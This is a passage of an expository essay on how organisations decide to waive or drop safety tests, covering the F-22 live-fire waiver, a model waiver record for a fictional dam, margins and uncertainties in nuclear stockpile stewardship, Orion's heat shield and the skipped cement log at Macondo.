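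The NRC could still have tested part of the leak model fairly. If 3% of tests done about three years apart reveal a hidden leak, then roughly 9% of tests done ten years apart should reveal one. The NRC could have written down that prediction in 1995 and lengthened the interval further only if later results matched it. The industry collected leak results from 1995 to 2007 to support longer intervals, so the data for this comparison existed. But nobody can check the rest of the model this way, because there have been too few serious accidents to show how much a leak would add to the harm.

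Comparing predictions with results also requires many similar cases and failures that are fairly common. The rat trial had both, since 13 of the 45 drugs caused tumours. If only one drug in 100 caused tumours, there would be about a 64% chance of seeing none in 45 studies. A company could then predict "no tumours" every time, without looking at any evidence, and probably get a perfect score.

A risk model can estimate the probability of rarer failures from that of more common events, such as leaking valves. It still needs records from similar equipment, and few exist for the first reactor of a new type. Neither method suited the Shuttle's return-to-launch-site abort, which nobody had flown.

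With a one-off system, engineers can at least predict the result of a milder test before they run it. The Navy could have asked its modellers to forecast the damage from Milwaukee's second explosion, using only data from the first. If the forecast had been poor, the Navy would have had a strong reason not to rely on the models in place of the third shot. Even a good forecast would not have proved that the models could replace that shot, because equipment that survives one shock may break suddenly at a slightly stronger one.

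## Who may waive a test and what the record must contain

The Pentagon's test director ordered a third explosion beside USS Milwaukee, but the Navy stopped after two and later said it had completed all the required testing. Such disputes are less likely if the rules settle in advance who may waive a test and what that person must write down. The US law on live-fire testing, in which the military shoots at its own vehicles or aircraft to find out what enemy weapons would do to them, specifies both in unusual detail.

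### The live-fire law

Congress passed the law in October 1986, after many people had concluded from the Army's Bradley Fighting Vehicle that the armed forces paid too little attention to whether equipment and crews would survive a hit. The law is now section 4172 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, and was section 2366 before 2022.

The law requires testing by default. If a major weapon system has features to protect its users, the Pentagon may build only small early batches until it has finished realistic survivability tests and reported the results to Congress. In a "full-up, full-scale" test, testers must fire at a complete system, loaded with the fuel and explosives it would normally carry, using the munitions it is likely to face in combat. The test must happen early enough for engineers to correct any faults before production increases. The programme pays for the test from its own budget,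 so its manager has a financial reason to want a waiver.

The Secretary of Defense may waive the test if it would be "unreasonably expensive and impractical". The law requires both conditions, so a high price alone is not enough, but it defines neither. A price could be unreasonable compared with the cost of the whole programme, the money left in the budget, or the information the test would produce. These comparisons can lead to different conclusions, as they did for the F-22 fighter.

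The Secretary must certify the decision to Congress. Congress does not have to approve it but can pass a law to overrule the Secretary. According to AcqNotes' *Live Fire Test and Evaluation Waiver*, a reference page on defence purchasing, the Pentagon's acquisition chief may sign the certification instead.

The certification is due before the system enters full development, at a decision point called Milestone B (formerly Milestone II). Programmes that start at that point or later must send it as soon as practicable afterwards. The early deadline makes it harder for a manager to use a waiver to avoid a test that the finished design seems likely to fail. But the design may still exist mostly on paper at that stage, so nobody can estimate very accurately what the test would cost or reveal.

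The Secretary must also send Congress a plan that explains how the Pentagon will evaluate the system instead and assesses other possible methods. In 1994 Congress specified that the Pentagon could shoot at components and larger assemblies and combine the results with design analysis, computer models and combat data. According to AcqNotes, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, must approve the plan. The law allows no waiver without such a plan, except that the President may suspend any part of the law during war or mobilisation.

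### How the F-22 missed its deadline

According to the National Research Council's *Origin of Testing Requirements*, the Air Force seems never to have planned a full-up, full-scale test of the F-22 stealth fighter. The Air Force estimated that the test would cost about $250m, and it did not want to lose aircraft that it needed for other tests.

The F-22 passed Milestone II in mid-1991 without a waiver. That October Brigadier General James Fain, who ran the programme office, recommended asking for one because the Pentagon's lawyers had decided that the law required a full-up test. James O'Bryon, the Pentagon official responsible for live-fire testing, had met Fain in June and left believing that the programme would include such a test. In August 1992 O'Bryon complained that the plan still lacked the test, apparently unaware that Fain had recommended a waiver ten months earlier.

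The Pentagon did not request the waiver for another year. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and engineering, was then studying live-fire testing of aircraft. Some people in the Air Force and the Pentagon apparently hoped it would recommend a weaker requirement. In January 1993 the committee instead concluded unanimously that, however well the smaller tests went, the law required a full-up, full-scale test unless the Secretary granted a waiver. In October the Pentagon's general counsel asked Congress to pass a law permitting a retroactive waiver and enclosed an alternative test plan.

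The aircraft had not changed since 1991 in any way that explained the request. By missing the deadline, the Pentagon had moved the decision from the Secretary to Congress, which seems a reasonable penalty for lateness. But the F-22 was by then more than two years into development, so a refusal would have been more disruptive than an earlier one.

### Why programmes did not ask

The F-22 was typical. No aircraft programme that the 1993 committee examined had asked for a waiver, according to *Live Fire Test Programs of the Three Services*, a chapter of its report (National Academies Press). This was partly excusable, because most of the programmes were well under way when Congress passed the law, and Congress had given no guidance on the transition. The Pentagon's guidelines were also unclear, and the armed forces took them to mean that smaller tests were enough. For the C-17, a large transport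 aircraft, Pentagon officials agreed during a temporary reshuffle of staff that testing part of the wing's leading edge would satisfy the law.

The other reason was fear of stigma. The committee thought a typical programme manager saw the full-up test as an "unquantifiable, but potentially catastrophic, risk to his program". The test came late, other people controlled much of it, and nobody had defined how much damage was acceptable.

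A manager who thinks this way has more to gain from arguing that the rule doesn't apply than from requesting a waiver, because a request creates a record and may be refused. If waivers damage careers, the most doubtful decisions are likely to go unrecorded. The National Research Council's later committee suspected that this reluctance explained why the F-22 office had not requested a precautionary waiver before the deadline.

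The 1993 committee recommended a single method of comparing risks and benefits. The Pentagon would use it to decide whether a full-up test of a particular aircraft was unreasonably expensive and impractical, and to judge the alternative plan. The committee also wanted the Secretary to enforce the rules, require a full justification for each waiver, treat all programmes alike and ensure that requesting a waiver carried no stigma. A common method would help with the stigma, since a manager could point to a calculation instead of appearing to ask for a favour. Officials would still need to reject weak requests, or waivers would become routine.

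New Pentagon guidelines in January 1994 made the requirement clear. A year later the Pentagon still had no mature method for comparing costs and benefits.

### The verdict on the F-22

Congress did not pass the retroactive waiver in 1993 or 1994. It asked for a study, which became the National Research Council's *Live Fire Testing of the F-22* (1995). The committee recommended that Congress permit the waiver because a full-up test would be impractical and offer little benefit for its cost. According to the council's *Executive Summary*, a test on the ground does not reproduce flight. A weapon can also hit an aircraft in practically endless ways, and the Air Force could afford to destroy very few aircraft, so the results would be little guide to the aircraft's overall chances of survival. Most of the experts the committee met expected to learn more from shooting at components and assemblies.

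The small number of shots matters less if a full-scale test is meant to discover weaknesses rather than measure how common they are. One shot can reveal that damage spreads between systems in an unexpected way. Testers told the 1993 committee that they very seldom saw an unanticipated result. Others who had watched live-fire tests disagreed, and the committee noted that even the expected kind of damage was often much larger or smaller than predicted.

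Supporters of the law also argued, about the C-17, that an aircraft too expensive to shoot at in a test is too expensive to send near the front line. This is less convincing, because a destructive test is almost certain to damage the aircraft, while most flights in a war zone do not, and the flights also serve a military purpose. But the argument does work against planners who drop the test because they expect the aircraft to stay out of danger, since commanders would then have to make sure it does.

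Some people argued that cost should not decide whether to run the F-22 test, because its price was less than 0.5% of the programme's total cost. The committee took the right approach in replying that, even if it were given an extra $250m for work on vulnerability, it would not spend the money on a full-up test.

But the committee admitted that it had no good method for estimating the benefit, and it relied on judgement. DOT&E's *F-22 Raptor (ATF)* (1999) gives a cost of about $98m to build each F-22, so the test would cost as much as two and a half aircraft. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the test would reveal a serious fault that engineers could fix and that no other test would find. The test would then break even only if the repair saved about 25 aircraft, out of a planned fleet of 339 that the Air Force expected enemies to hit very rarely. If the chance was 50%, saving five would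 be enough. This rough calculation leaves out the pilots' lives and the cost of the repair, but it shows that people needed to argue about the chance of finding such a fault.

The committee also wanted more of the smaller tests. The Air Force had not planned to find out how direct hits would affect some important structures near the tail, and its vulnerability specifications left out the aircraft's own missiles and ammunition. The committee recommended testing large assemblies too, partly because the F-22 would serve for decades and probably take on other missions. A fighter that attacks ground targets from low altitude is much easier to hit, so the Air Force would have to reconsider how much damage the aircraft should be able to take.

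### What the substitute tests found

The U.S. Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1997* (1996) included a section on live-fire testing of the F-22. According to DOT&E's *F-22 Raptor* (1997), the Pentagon granted the waiver with Congress's agreement in August 1997, when it approved the overall test plan. This was six years after the deadline.

Testers fired about 80 shots that year, mainly to study fires in dry bays, the equipment compartments near the fuel tanks. Some bays caught fire more easily than DOT&E wanted, and computer models predicted the fires poorly. In other tests, they studied the pressure wave that a projectile creates when it hits a full tank. Because of the early results, engineers redesigned the wing with titanium spars, an extra rib and more fasteners. These findings support the committee's view that smaller tests could reveal faults worth fixing,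 and suggest that analysis alone would have been a poor substitute.

The live-fire law can force the Pentagon to obtain a result but does not require anyone to fix the problems found, and the Air Force did not act on everything it learned. DOT&E believed that the main landing gear bay was significantly vulnerable to fire and that engineers could develop a system to put fires out. The Air Force cancelled that system, and DOT&E asked it to reconsider.

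The Air Force had planned to build a wing for one later test but used an early flight-test aircraft instead, which was cheaper and more realistic. In October 2002, testers fired at the wing's leading edge on an F-22 without its tails, engines and electronics, according to DOT&E's *F/A-22 Raptor* (2003). Live-fire tests had by then revealed several vulnerabilities that engineers were trying to resolve. The live-fire programme ended in 2004, shortly before the decision on full production, according to DOT&E's *F/A-22 Advanced Tactical Fighter* (2004).

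The Air Force eventually ran a test that was more realistic than shooting at components and much cheaper than the one it had waived. A waiver in 1991 could have provided for this test with a condition that reopened the decision once the Air Force no longer needed one of its flight-test aircraft.

DOT&E attached a condition of this kind to a more recent decision about the F-22, to which the Air Force wanted to add new fuel tanks, pylons and sensor pods. According to *F-22A* (2024), DOT&E accepted an updated analysis without a new live-fire programme, on the assumption that the analysis would not reveal significant new vulnerabilities or gaps in the data.

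### Separating the waiver from the schedule

The Pentagon's acquisition chief can sign a live-fire waiver but is also responsible for buying weapons on time and within budget. In January 2021 Ellen Lord, who then held the post, waived important survivability tests for the F-15EX fighter. The Air Force expected this to save $108m and at least a year, according to Inside Defense. Lord notified Congress three days after approving the waiver and left office within days. The waiver may have been sound, but she would no longer be in office to answer for it. A decision record should therefore name the approver's post as well as the person, so that a successor inherits the responsibility.

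After the Space Shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the accident board recommended an independent engineering authority that would own the technical requirements, grant all waivers from them, and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA's rules for spaceflight projects, as revised in 2021, divide this role among technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health. Their funding does not depend on the project, and a project manager cannot simply overrule them.

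When a decision leaves people in danger, the technical authorities must find the risk acceptable, the people exposed to it must consent, and the manager must accept it. Under this rule, John Young's refusal to fly the return-to-launch-site abort would have been enough to stop the test. The rule is harder to apply to people on the ground, who may not know about the decision and usually have nobody to consent for them.

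NASA also has a procedure for dissent. Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or lodge a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, both sides write down the facts they agree on, where they differ and why, and take the dispute to the next level of management, and if necessary as far as the head of the agency. This takes time, and an engineer who works with a project every day may still be reluctant to oppose it. But the procedure would probably have revealed the misunderstanding between Fain and O'Bryon in 1991.

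At the Pentagon, DOT&E provides part of this independence by approving the alternative plan. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to end its contractor support and cut its own staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader). He said that some of its work was redundant and that the change would save more than $300m a year. A copy of the U.S. Code's *Major systems and munitions programs* dated August 2026 has the same wording on tests and waivers as before. DOT&E therefore has about half as many people to carry out the same legal duties, including deciding whether a substitute is good enough.

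The F-22 provides little evidence about the effect of these cuts. DOT&E (2025) judged the tests of one upgrade inadequate for determining the aircraft's effectiveness in combat, and the office had observed only the live missile firings among the upgrade's integrated tests. But the upgrade's main flight tests took place in fiscal 2024, before the cuts, and the testing was inadequate because the aircraft lacked equipment for realistic mock battles. The office still considered the evidence on survivability adequate. A smaller staff might do harm by approving a weak alternative plan that a larger staff would have questioned, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

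### A model decision record

The live-fire law requires the Pentagon to state its grounds for waiving a test and describe the substitute. It does not require the Pentagon to record dissent, identify who bears the risk or say when it will reconsider. The example record below includes all of these. It is for a fictional dam whose owner wants to avoid a dangerous test of a flood gate.

| Entry | Harrow Dam, flood gate 2 |
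|---|---|
| Assumption | The hoist can open the gate fully when the reservoir is at flood level. |
| Test dropped | Opening the gate fully at flood level, which the regulator requires every ten years. |
| Grounds | *Danger to people:* filling the reservoir for the test would leave no room for a storm, and the released water would flood a road and a campsite. *Damage:* the water could wash away part of the riverbank. *Cost:* $3m in lost electricity, which would not justify a waiver by itself. |
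| Substitute | Engineers opened the gate with the water 12, 8 and 4 metres below flood level. The hoist had to pull with a force of 41, 51 and 62 tonnes. The engineers had predicted 61 for the last test. They calculate that it would need 74 tonnes at flood level. |
| Demonstrated level | 62 tonnes, with the water 4 metres below flood level. |
| Unverified margin | The manufacturer calculates that the hoist can pull 90 tonnes, which gives a margin of 16. No test has reached any of it. The last 12 tonnes of the requirement also rest on calculation. |
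| Who bears the risk | The 2,300 people who live downstream. The owner explained the proposal at a public meeting on 3 March 2026. The town council did not object, but asked for a warning siren. |
| Dissent | Ruth Amsel, the maintenance engineer, thinks that rust in the hinges could make the gate much harder to move near flood level. She wants a test at 2 metres below. The approver considers this unsafe during the spring floods, but has ordered the owner to inspect the hinges by 30 June and the regulator to reconsider her test in September. |
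| Approver | The chief engineer of the state dam regulator, 14 April 2026. The owner requested the waiver and had no vote. |
| Reopening conditions | The waiver ends on 14 April 2031. The regulator must reconsider it sooner if the hoist needs more than 65 tonnes in the yearly test at 4 metres below flood level, if inspectors find rust in the hinges, if the owner alters the gate or hoist, or if a similar gate fails at another dam. |

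The separate grounds would matter if the owner later moved the campsite and raised the road. The lost electricity would still cost $3m, but according to the record, that cost alone does not justify the waiver. The regulator would have to decide whether the remaining dangers did.

Amsel's dissent is useful because she names a cause that an inspector can check, whereas "Some staff expressed concern" would give the inspector nothing to look for. The approver also had to answer her, so a later reader can judge whether the answer was reasonable and whether the owner carried out the inspection.

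The 65-tonne limit works in a similar way. Anyone who reads the dam's yearly test result can tell whether the regulator has to look again, whereas DOT&E's condition for the F-22 requires somebody to decide which new vulnerabilities are "significant", and the people who want to keep the waiver may set a high standard.

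## Operating with a margin that no test has confirmed

The hoist at Harrow Dam has a claimed margin of 16 tonnes, but nobody can tell from that figure alone whether to rely on it. The margin is comfortable if the calculations could be wrong by 5 tonnes, but if they could be wrong by 20, the hoist might be too weak for a flood. Since 1992, the US nuclear weapons laboratories have had to vouch for their weapons without exploding one, and they compare margins with uncertainties using a method called *quantification of margins and uncertainties*, or QMU.

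### Comparing the margin with the uncertainty

In QMU, the margin M is the gap between predicted performance and the requirement, and the uncertainty U is how much smaller that gap could really be. The ratio M/U measures confidence. If the error in M can never exceed U, a ratio above 1 means the system meets its requirement, and a ratio below 1 means it might not.

Suppose a structure must withstand a load of 100 units and engineers predict that it can withstand 130, so the margin M is 30. They have tested it to 67 and, judging by how well their predictions matched the results, they put the uncertainty U at 25. The ratio M/U is 1.2. If they had tested it only to 50, they would know less about how it behaves under heavy loads and might put U at 40, which would lower the ratio to 0.75.

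| | Tested to 67 | Tested to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin (M) | 30 | 30 |
| Uncertainty (U) | 25 | 40 |
| M/U | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Predicted strength minus U | 105 | 90 |
| Chance that the structure is too weak, if U is one standard deviation | 12% | 23% |
| Chance that the structure is too weak, if U is two standard deviations | 0.8% | 7% |

The claimed margin is 30 in both columns, so an owner who reports only the margin can drop the more severe test without appearing to lose anything.

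The last two rows assume that errors follow a bell curve, whose spread statisticians measure in standard deviations. The same ratio of 1.2 can mean a 12% chance of failure or a chance below 1%, depending on what U covers, so engineers have to state what it covers. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, part of a 2009 review for Congress, reported that the laboratories had no agreed definition of U.

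There is no standard for how high the ratio should be. Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005) reviewed the method in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* for JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. They calculated that a gap of three standard deviations gives better than 99.8% assurance if errors follow a bell curve. They call this a ratio of 2 because they subtract U from M before dividing. If large errors are more common than a bell curve predicts, the gap has to be much wider.

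### Where the uncertainty comes from

Engineers can reduce some of U by measuring materials more carefully or manufacturing parts more consistently. Errors in the model itself are harder to deal with. The National Academies found that weapons simulations left out some physical effects and treated others crudely, that computers were too slow to run the best models accurately, and that there were few experiments to check the results against. Scientists can measure a model's error only by comparing its results with experiments. If nobody has done a particular experiment, they have to judge how closely it resembles earlier ones.

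The same is true of the structure in the example. Up to a load of 67, the engineers can show how far their predictions were from the measurements. Beyond 67, they have to assume that nothing new starts to happen.

Eardley and colleagues explained the danger with a petrol engine. Weakening the spark barely changes the engine's energy output until the spark is too weak to light the fuel, and then the engine produces nothing. They called this sudden drop a "cliff". Someone who tested only strong sparks would not know where the cliff was. Similarly, a column may bend slightly more with each increase in load and then buckle.

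It also matters whether an error affects one copy of a system or all of them. In an example from the National Academies, loose manufacturing causes 10% of devices to fail, so using two devices raises the chance that at least one works from 90% to 99%. But if the 10% is instead the chance that scientists have misunderstood the material, in which case every device would fail, a second device doesn't help. An unverified margin often carries this shared risk, because every copy of a design depends on the same untested assumption.

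Since U depends on experts' judgement, it would help to know how often the experts are wrong. Eardley and colleagues proposed counting the US nuclear tests that had surprised their planners. From informal conversations, they guessed about 24 in nearly 1,200, or 2%, and suggested that an outside historian make a proper count. Any organisation that writes down its predictions before testing could do the same. However, tests regularly exposed these experts' mistakes, and experts who have never seen a test may be wrong more often.

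### How the United States stopped nuclear testing

The United States carried out 1,054 explosive nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). In 1992 Congress passed, and President George H. W. Bush signed, the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment, which stopped testing for nine months. Arms Control Today's *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019) explains that Congress recognised that the weapons still had to be safe and reliable, and allowed up to 15 more tests before 30 September 1996.

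These tests were to be mainly for safety. Under the Senate's version, the President could use one a year to check reliability (Los Angeles Times, *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*). A minister told Parliament that Britain could carry out three tests in the same period (Hansard, 1992). After the deadline, the United States could test again only if another country did.

The United States conducted none of the 15 tests. President Clinton continued the moratorium in 1993 for largely diplomatic reasons, which had also been the main grounds in Congress. George Mitchell, the Senate majority leader, had argued that a halt would help Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, against military men who wanted to rebuild the nuclear arsenal. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, doubted it would discourage countries such as Iraq and North Korea from seeking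 nuclear weapons.

By 1996 Clinton's officials were negotiating a treaty to ban all nuclear tests. In a letter printed in the Congressional Record, the White House opposed Senators Kyl and Reid's amendment on testing because it could delay or derail the talks. The energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, said the testing moratorium had contributed significantly to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

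The government could therefore accept that a test might reveal a fault in a warhead and still think that other countries' reactions would do more harm. Unlike the Navy's fear that a test would damage Milwaukee, that concern is not evidence of a weakness in what was being tested.

### What replaced the tests

In 1993 the US government began stockpile stewardship, a programme in which scientists inspect ageing nuclear weapons, simulate explosions on supercomputers and compare the results with data from old tests. They also run "subcritical" experiments, which stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States had carried out 34 of these by August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of US nuclear forces must assess the weapons, including whether testing needs to resume the following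 year. The laboratories began using quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) for these assessments in 2001, the National Academies reported.

Critics worry that scientists cannot estimate the uncertainty (U) well enough without tests. Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design the nuclear parts, cannot test a complete weapon and must rely heavily on simulation. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) described quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) as highly promising but at an early stage, with important differences in how the laboratories applied it. Some senior designers told Eardley and colleagues that younger ones were relying on simulations instead of learning to understand the old test data. Ageing adds to the difficulty because most of the weapons in the old tests were presumably younger than those now in the stockpile, so a warhead in storage can age beyond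 the tested range.

These concerns are serious, but a few new tests would address only some of them. Eardley and colleagues thought that the test record was too thin for confident statistics about the nuclear parts, and that resuming testing would not change this. New tests might still expose an unexpected fault, as a single shot at an F-22 could have done. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, argues in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz* that stewardship lets the country be "more confident than ever" in its weapons. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because much of the evidence is secret.

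The case for testing is stronger when designers want to change a warhead. The National Academies thought that a new design could in principle enter service without a nuclear test if it was close enough to designs that had passed one. They asked the laboratories to look for ways to measure that closeness. Aircraft manufacturers face the same problem when they argue that a new cabin resembles an old one.

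### The dispute over resuming tests

In October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. American officials accuse Russia and China of secretly setting off small nuclear explosions, which both countries deny. Thomas DiNanno of the State Department told senators in March 2026 that this put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage", according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*. He also said the administration had not decided what its own programme would look like.

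The evidence of Chinese testing is disputed. Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, said data from Kazakhstan pointed to a Chinese explosion in June 2020. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found no convincing evidence of one, and the head of the test-ban treaty's monitoring organisation said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, according to the Slovenian report *ZDA načrtujejo obnovitev jedrskih poskusov*. In August 2026, Yeaw was still using the suspected tests to justify preparations, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*.

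Meanwhile, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratories, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada on 30 September 2026 to help it recognise small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Better detection could help settle what China is doing, which an American nuclear test could not.

Some experts want tests to confirm that ageing weapons work. But the administration has mostly based its public argument on what other countries are doing, and a head of the NNSA said in 2024 that there were "no technical reasons" to test. Opponents argue that Russia and China would gain more from a general return to testing because they have run fewer tests and have weaker computers.

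The kind of nuclear test that the United States stays ready to conduct would also do little to reduce the uncertainty, U. The Congressional Research Service quotes a policy of being able to explode an existing weapon within 36 months, with "limited diagnostics". Scientists would learn whether that weapon worked but would have few measurements to show how close it had come to failing.

### Orion's heat shield

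NASA relied on an unverified margin in its Orion spacecraft and then had a chance to check it. Orion carries astronauts to the Moon and back. Its heat shield is made of blocks of Avcoat, a material that chars and wears away as the capsule re-enters the atmosphere. On the uncrewed first flight, Artemis I, pieces of the charred layer broke off in more than 100 places. Such damage could expose a crew to heat, and the debris could hit the parachutes, according to Smithsonian magazine's *NASA’s Orion Capsule Heat Shield Wore Away in More Than 100 Places*.

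NASA reported that engineers examined about 200 Avcoat samples and data from sensors inside the shield. They concluded that gas had built up in the material faster than it could escape, and the pressure had cracked the char. Areas that let gas through more easily did not suffer the same damage. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* reports that the re-entry path was a large part of the cause. Orion had flown a "skip entry", in which a capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises and then descends again.

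FOX Weather's *Artemis II's safe return hinges on its heat shield* reports that NASA had tested Avcoat on the ground before the flight, but at higher heating rates than Orion then met. The milder heating in flight caused the damage. Because a system may survive severe conditions and still fail in milder ones, the demonstrated level can't always be a single number.

NASA kept the Artemis II heat shield, which had the same basic design as the one on Artemis I, but shortened the maximum distance Orion could fly between entering the atmosphere and splashing down, so that the shield would spend less time at the temperatures that had caused the damage. The target fell from 2,300 nautical miles to about 1,700, according to Starlust's *Artemis II heat shield vs Artemis I*. Engineers supported the decision with tests in an arc jet, which blasts samples with extremely hot gas. They also found that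 some bolts connecting Orion's two main sections had melted and eroded on Artemis I. For Artemis II they altered the bolts slightly and added heat-resistant material around them, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024).

Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals* recalls that Charles Camarda, a former astronaut, compared the plan to Russian roulette. John Young had reportedly used the same phrase to refuse a test, but Camarda was objecting to a mission. NASA could reply that a lot of Avcoat remained on the Artemis I shield after the damage. Still, small samples in an arc jet cannot show how a whole shield will behave, so the first full test of the new reentry path had four people on board.

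The Artemis II crew landed safely on 10 April 2026. NASA later counted nine spots of char loss on the heat shield, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and said the shield had performed in line with its predictions. This is good evidence for NASA's explanation of the earlier damage, because engineers changed the re-entry path to reduce char loss and the loss fell about as much as they expected. It is weaker evidence about how much margin the shield has, since it comes from one flight and some char still broke off. The safe landing also doesn't prove Camarda wrong, because a flight can be unacceptably dangerous and still be likely to succeed.

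Artemis III's heat shield will use more evenly permeable Avcoat, so the Artemis II results apply to it only partly. Artemis III will also stay in low Earth orbit, so its capsule will return more slowly than one coming from the Moon. If NASA keeps the new material, its first return from the Moon will be on Artemis IV, planned for 2028.

### Four ways to manage an unverified margin

NASA's shorter re-entry was an *operating limit*. The owner of the structure tested only to 50 could also set one, by restricting the load to 80 units. M would rise from 30 to 50 and the ratio from 0.75 to 1.25, although nobody would have learned anything more about the structure's strength. U might fall too, because 80 is closer to the tested range.

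When a limit has prevented trouble for years, somebody may propose relaxing it and cite the good record, but that record comes only from loads below the limit. The limit's owner should write down the reason for it and the evidence that would justify changing it. For Orion, that evidence could be tests of the new Avcoat under the heating of a longer re-entry, but not a series of uneventful short re-entries.

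*Monitoring* means measuring the system in use and acting if the margin shrinks. The National Academies thought M/U was most useful for this. For example, designers can calculate how the ratio changes as the gas in a weapon's gas bottle ages, and replace the bottle in time. But monitoring helps only if there is enough time to act between the first sign of damage and the failure. Artemis I's sensors helped engineers explain the char loss afterwards, but a crew on the way down could have done little about it. Monitoring also lapses when sensors break, when nobody has to act on the readings, or when people gradually come to accept bad ones. A fixed trigger, like the 65-tonne limit in the Harrow Dam record, makes bad readings harder to accept.

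*Added protection*, such as the material around Orion's bolts, strengthens the system or provides a backup. It can also add uncertainty, as Eardley and colleagues warned. Suppose the owner braces the structure and engineers now predict that it can withstand 150 units, which raises M to 50. Nobody has tested the braced version, so U might rise from 40 to 50, making the ratio 1.0. The added protection is lost if people use it as a reason to demand more of the system. If the owner lets the load rise to 120, M falls back to 30 and the ratio to 0.6, which is worse than before the bracing.

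*Reopening conditions* are needed because the other three can fail without anyone noticing. The US moratorium has had several, and the yearly assessment is the most useful because named officials have to consider the question even when nothing has gone wrong. Clinton's officials also said the United States would leave the test-ban treaty if it lost confidence in a key weapon. The U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons* still lifts the ban if a foreign state tests. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, but the United States voluntarily continued its moratorium. The clause permitted testing but did not require anyone to re-examine the weapons.

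A reopening condition also becomes useless if nobody can run the test any more. The United States aims to be able to conduct a nuclear test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential decision, but the NNSA has had no separate budget for this since fiscal 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agency relies on other work, including subcritical experiments, to keep its staff and test site ready. This may be enough, since a 2012 study found that safety and environmental rules would delay a test more than missing equipment would. But without a separate budget, Congress cannot easily see whether the ability to test is declining.

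## How decisions to drop a test go wrong

The US nuclear weapons laboratories know exactly which test they gave up, and someone must state every year whether the country needs to resume it. Official inquiries into an oil well, a space telescope and a submersible found much less care. In each case, people went without a check that might have revealed the fault, then proceeded as if the check had found no problem.

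### The cement at Macondo

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, and the explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people. That morning BP, which ran the well, had sent home technicians who had come to check the cement at the bottom.

Cement fills the gap between a well's steel casing and the surrounding rock, and keeps oil and gas out of the well. It lies miles below the rig, so nobody can look at it. Technicians can instead lower an instrument that sends bursts of sound into the casing and records how the steel responds. The response depends on whether there is solid cement or liquid behind the steel. This record is called a *cement evaluation log*.

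In 2011 the chief counsel of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling published a reconstruction of the decision. BP had ordered the log from Schlumberger, an oilfield services company, for about $128,000. The technicians waited on the rig for more than a day. During a conference call at 7:30 a.m. on 20 April, BP concluded that it did not need them, and they left by helicopter at about 11:15. Skipping the log probably saved about eight hours of rig time.

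BP was following a decision tree that one of its engineers had drawn up five days earlier. Under it, BP would not run the log if the well lost no fluid while the crew was pumping the cement. The crew got back as much fluid as it pumped in, which drillers call "full returns". A second BP document set an even looser standard, under which the job counted as a success if the crew saw only partial returns.

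Full returns show that the cement has not leaked into the rock. They show little about where it ended up, whether drilling mud had contaminated it or left channels through it, or whether the nitrogen foam in it had stayed stable. BP's technical guidance did not list full returns as a sign that cement had sealed a well. The well had lost mud into the rock on 9 April, and the engineers worried it would happen again. To prevent this, they used less cement, pumped it slowly and circulated less mud beforehand, but each precaution made other kinds of failure more likely. The decision tree therefore covered only leakage into the rock, the failure BP had worked hardest to prevent.

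The log might not have saved the rig. The chief counsel thought the oil and gas had probably come up through the cement below a set of valves near the bottom of the casing, and the instrument could not have got past those valves to examine that cement. Logs also work best once the cement has fully hardened, which can take more than 48 hours, and the technicians left less than 11 hours after the crew finished pumping. But good cement outside the casing would have stopped the flow by itself, and the log could have found a channel there. On a rival account of the blowout, the casing burst near the bottom and the cement escaped through the hole. In that case the log would have shown the top of the cement in the wrong place, and BP could have tried a repair.

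The chief counsel accepted that most operators would not have run a log at that stage. He thought BP should have, partly because this was an unusually delicate cement job. BP was also about to replace the heavy mud in the well with seawater, which would leave the cement as the only barrier to the oil and gas. The decision tree did not account for either fact.

Saving money doesn't explain the choice well, at least if BP had thought it through. Skipping the log saved about $1.1m, even if the eight hours were worth $1m, and the disaster eventually cost BP more than $60bn. The log would have paid for itself if it lowered the chance of such a disaster by about one in 50,000. BP's engineers had little reason to make this comparison, because the cement was already good by their own rule.

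They were also counting on other checks. The day before, the pressure needed to circulate mud had been much lower than predicted, and BP concluded that a gauge was probably broken. There is no evidence that anyone tested the gauge. BP later said that the prediction had been wrong, but nobody on the rig knew that at the time. Some engineers felt comfortable going ahead because the crew would test the cement under pressure later. The crew ran that test on 20 April and misread the result. Each earlier check had seemed safe to skip because another would follow, and the people who interpreted the last check had already heard that the cement job had gone well.

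### Hubble's mirror

NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in April 1990 and announced two months later that it could not focus properly. Its main mirror, 2.4 metres across, was slightly too flat towards the edge. The fault, which hurt nobody, had shown up on two instruments years before launch.

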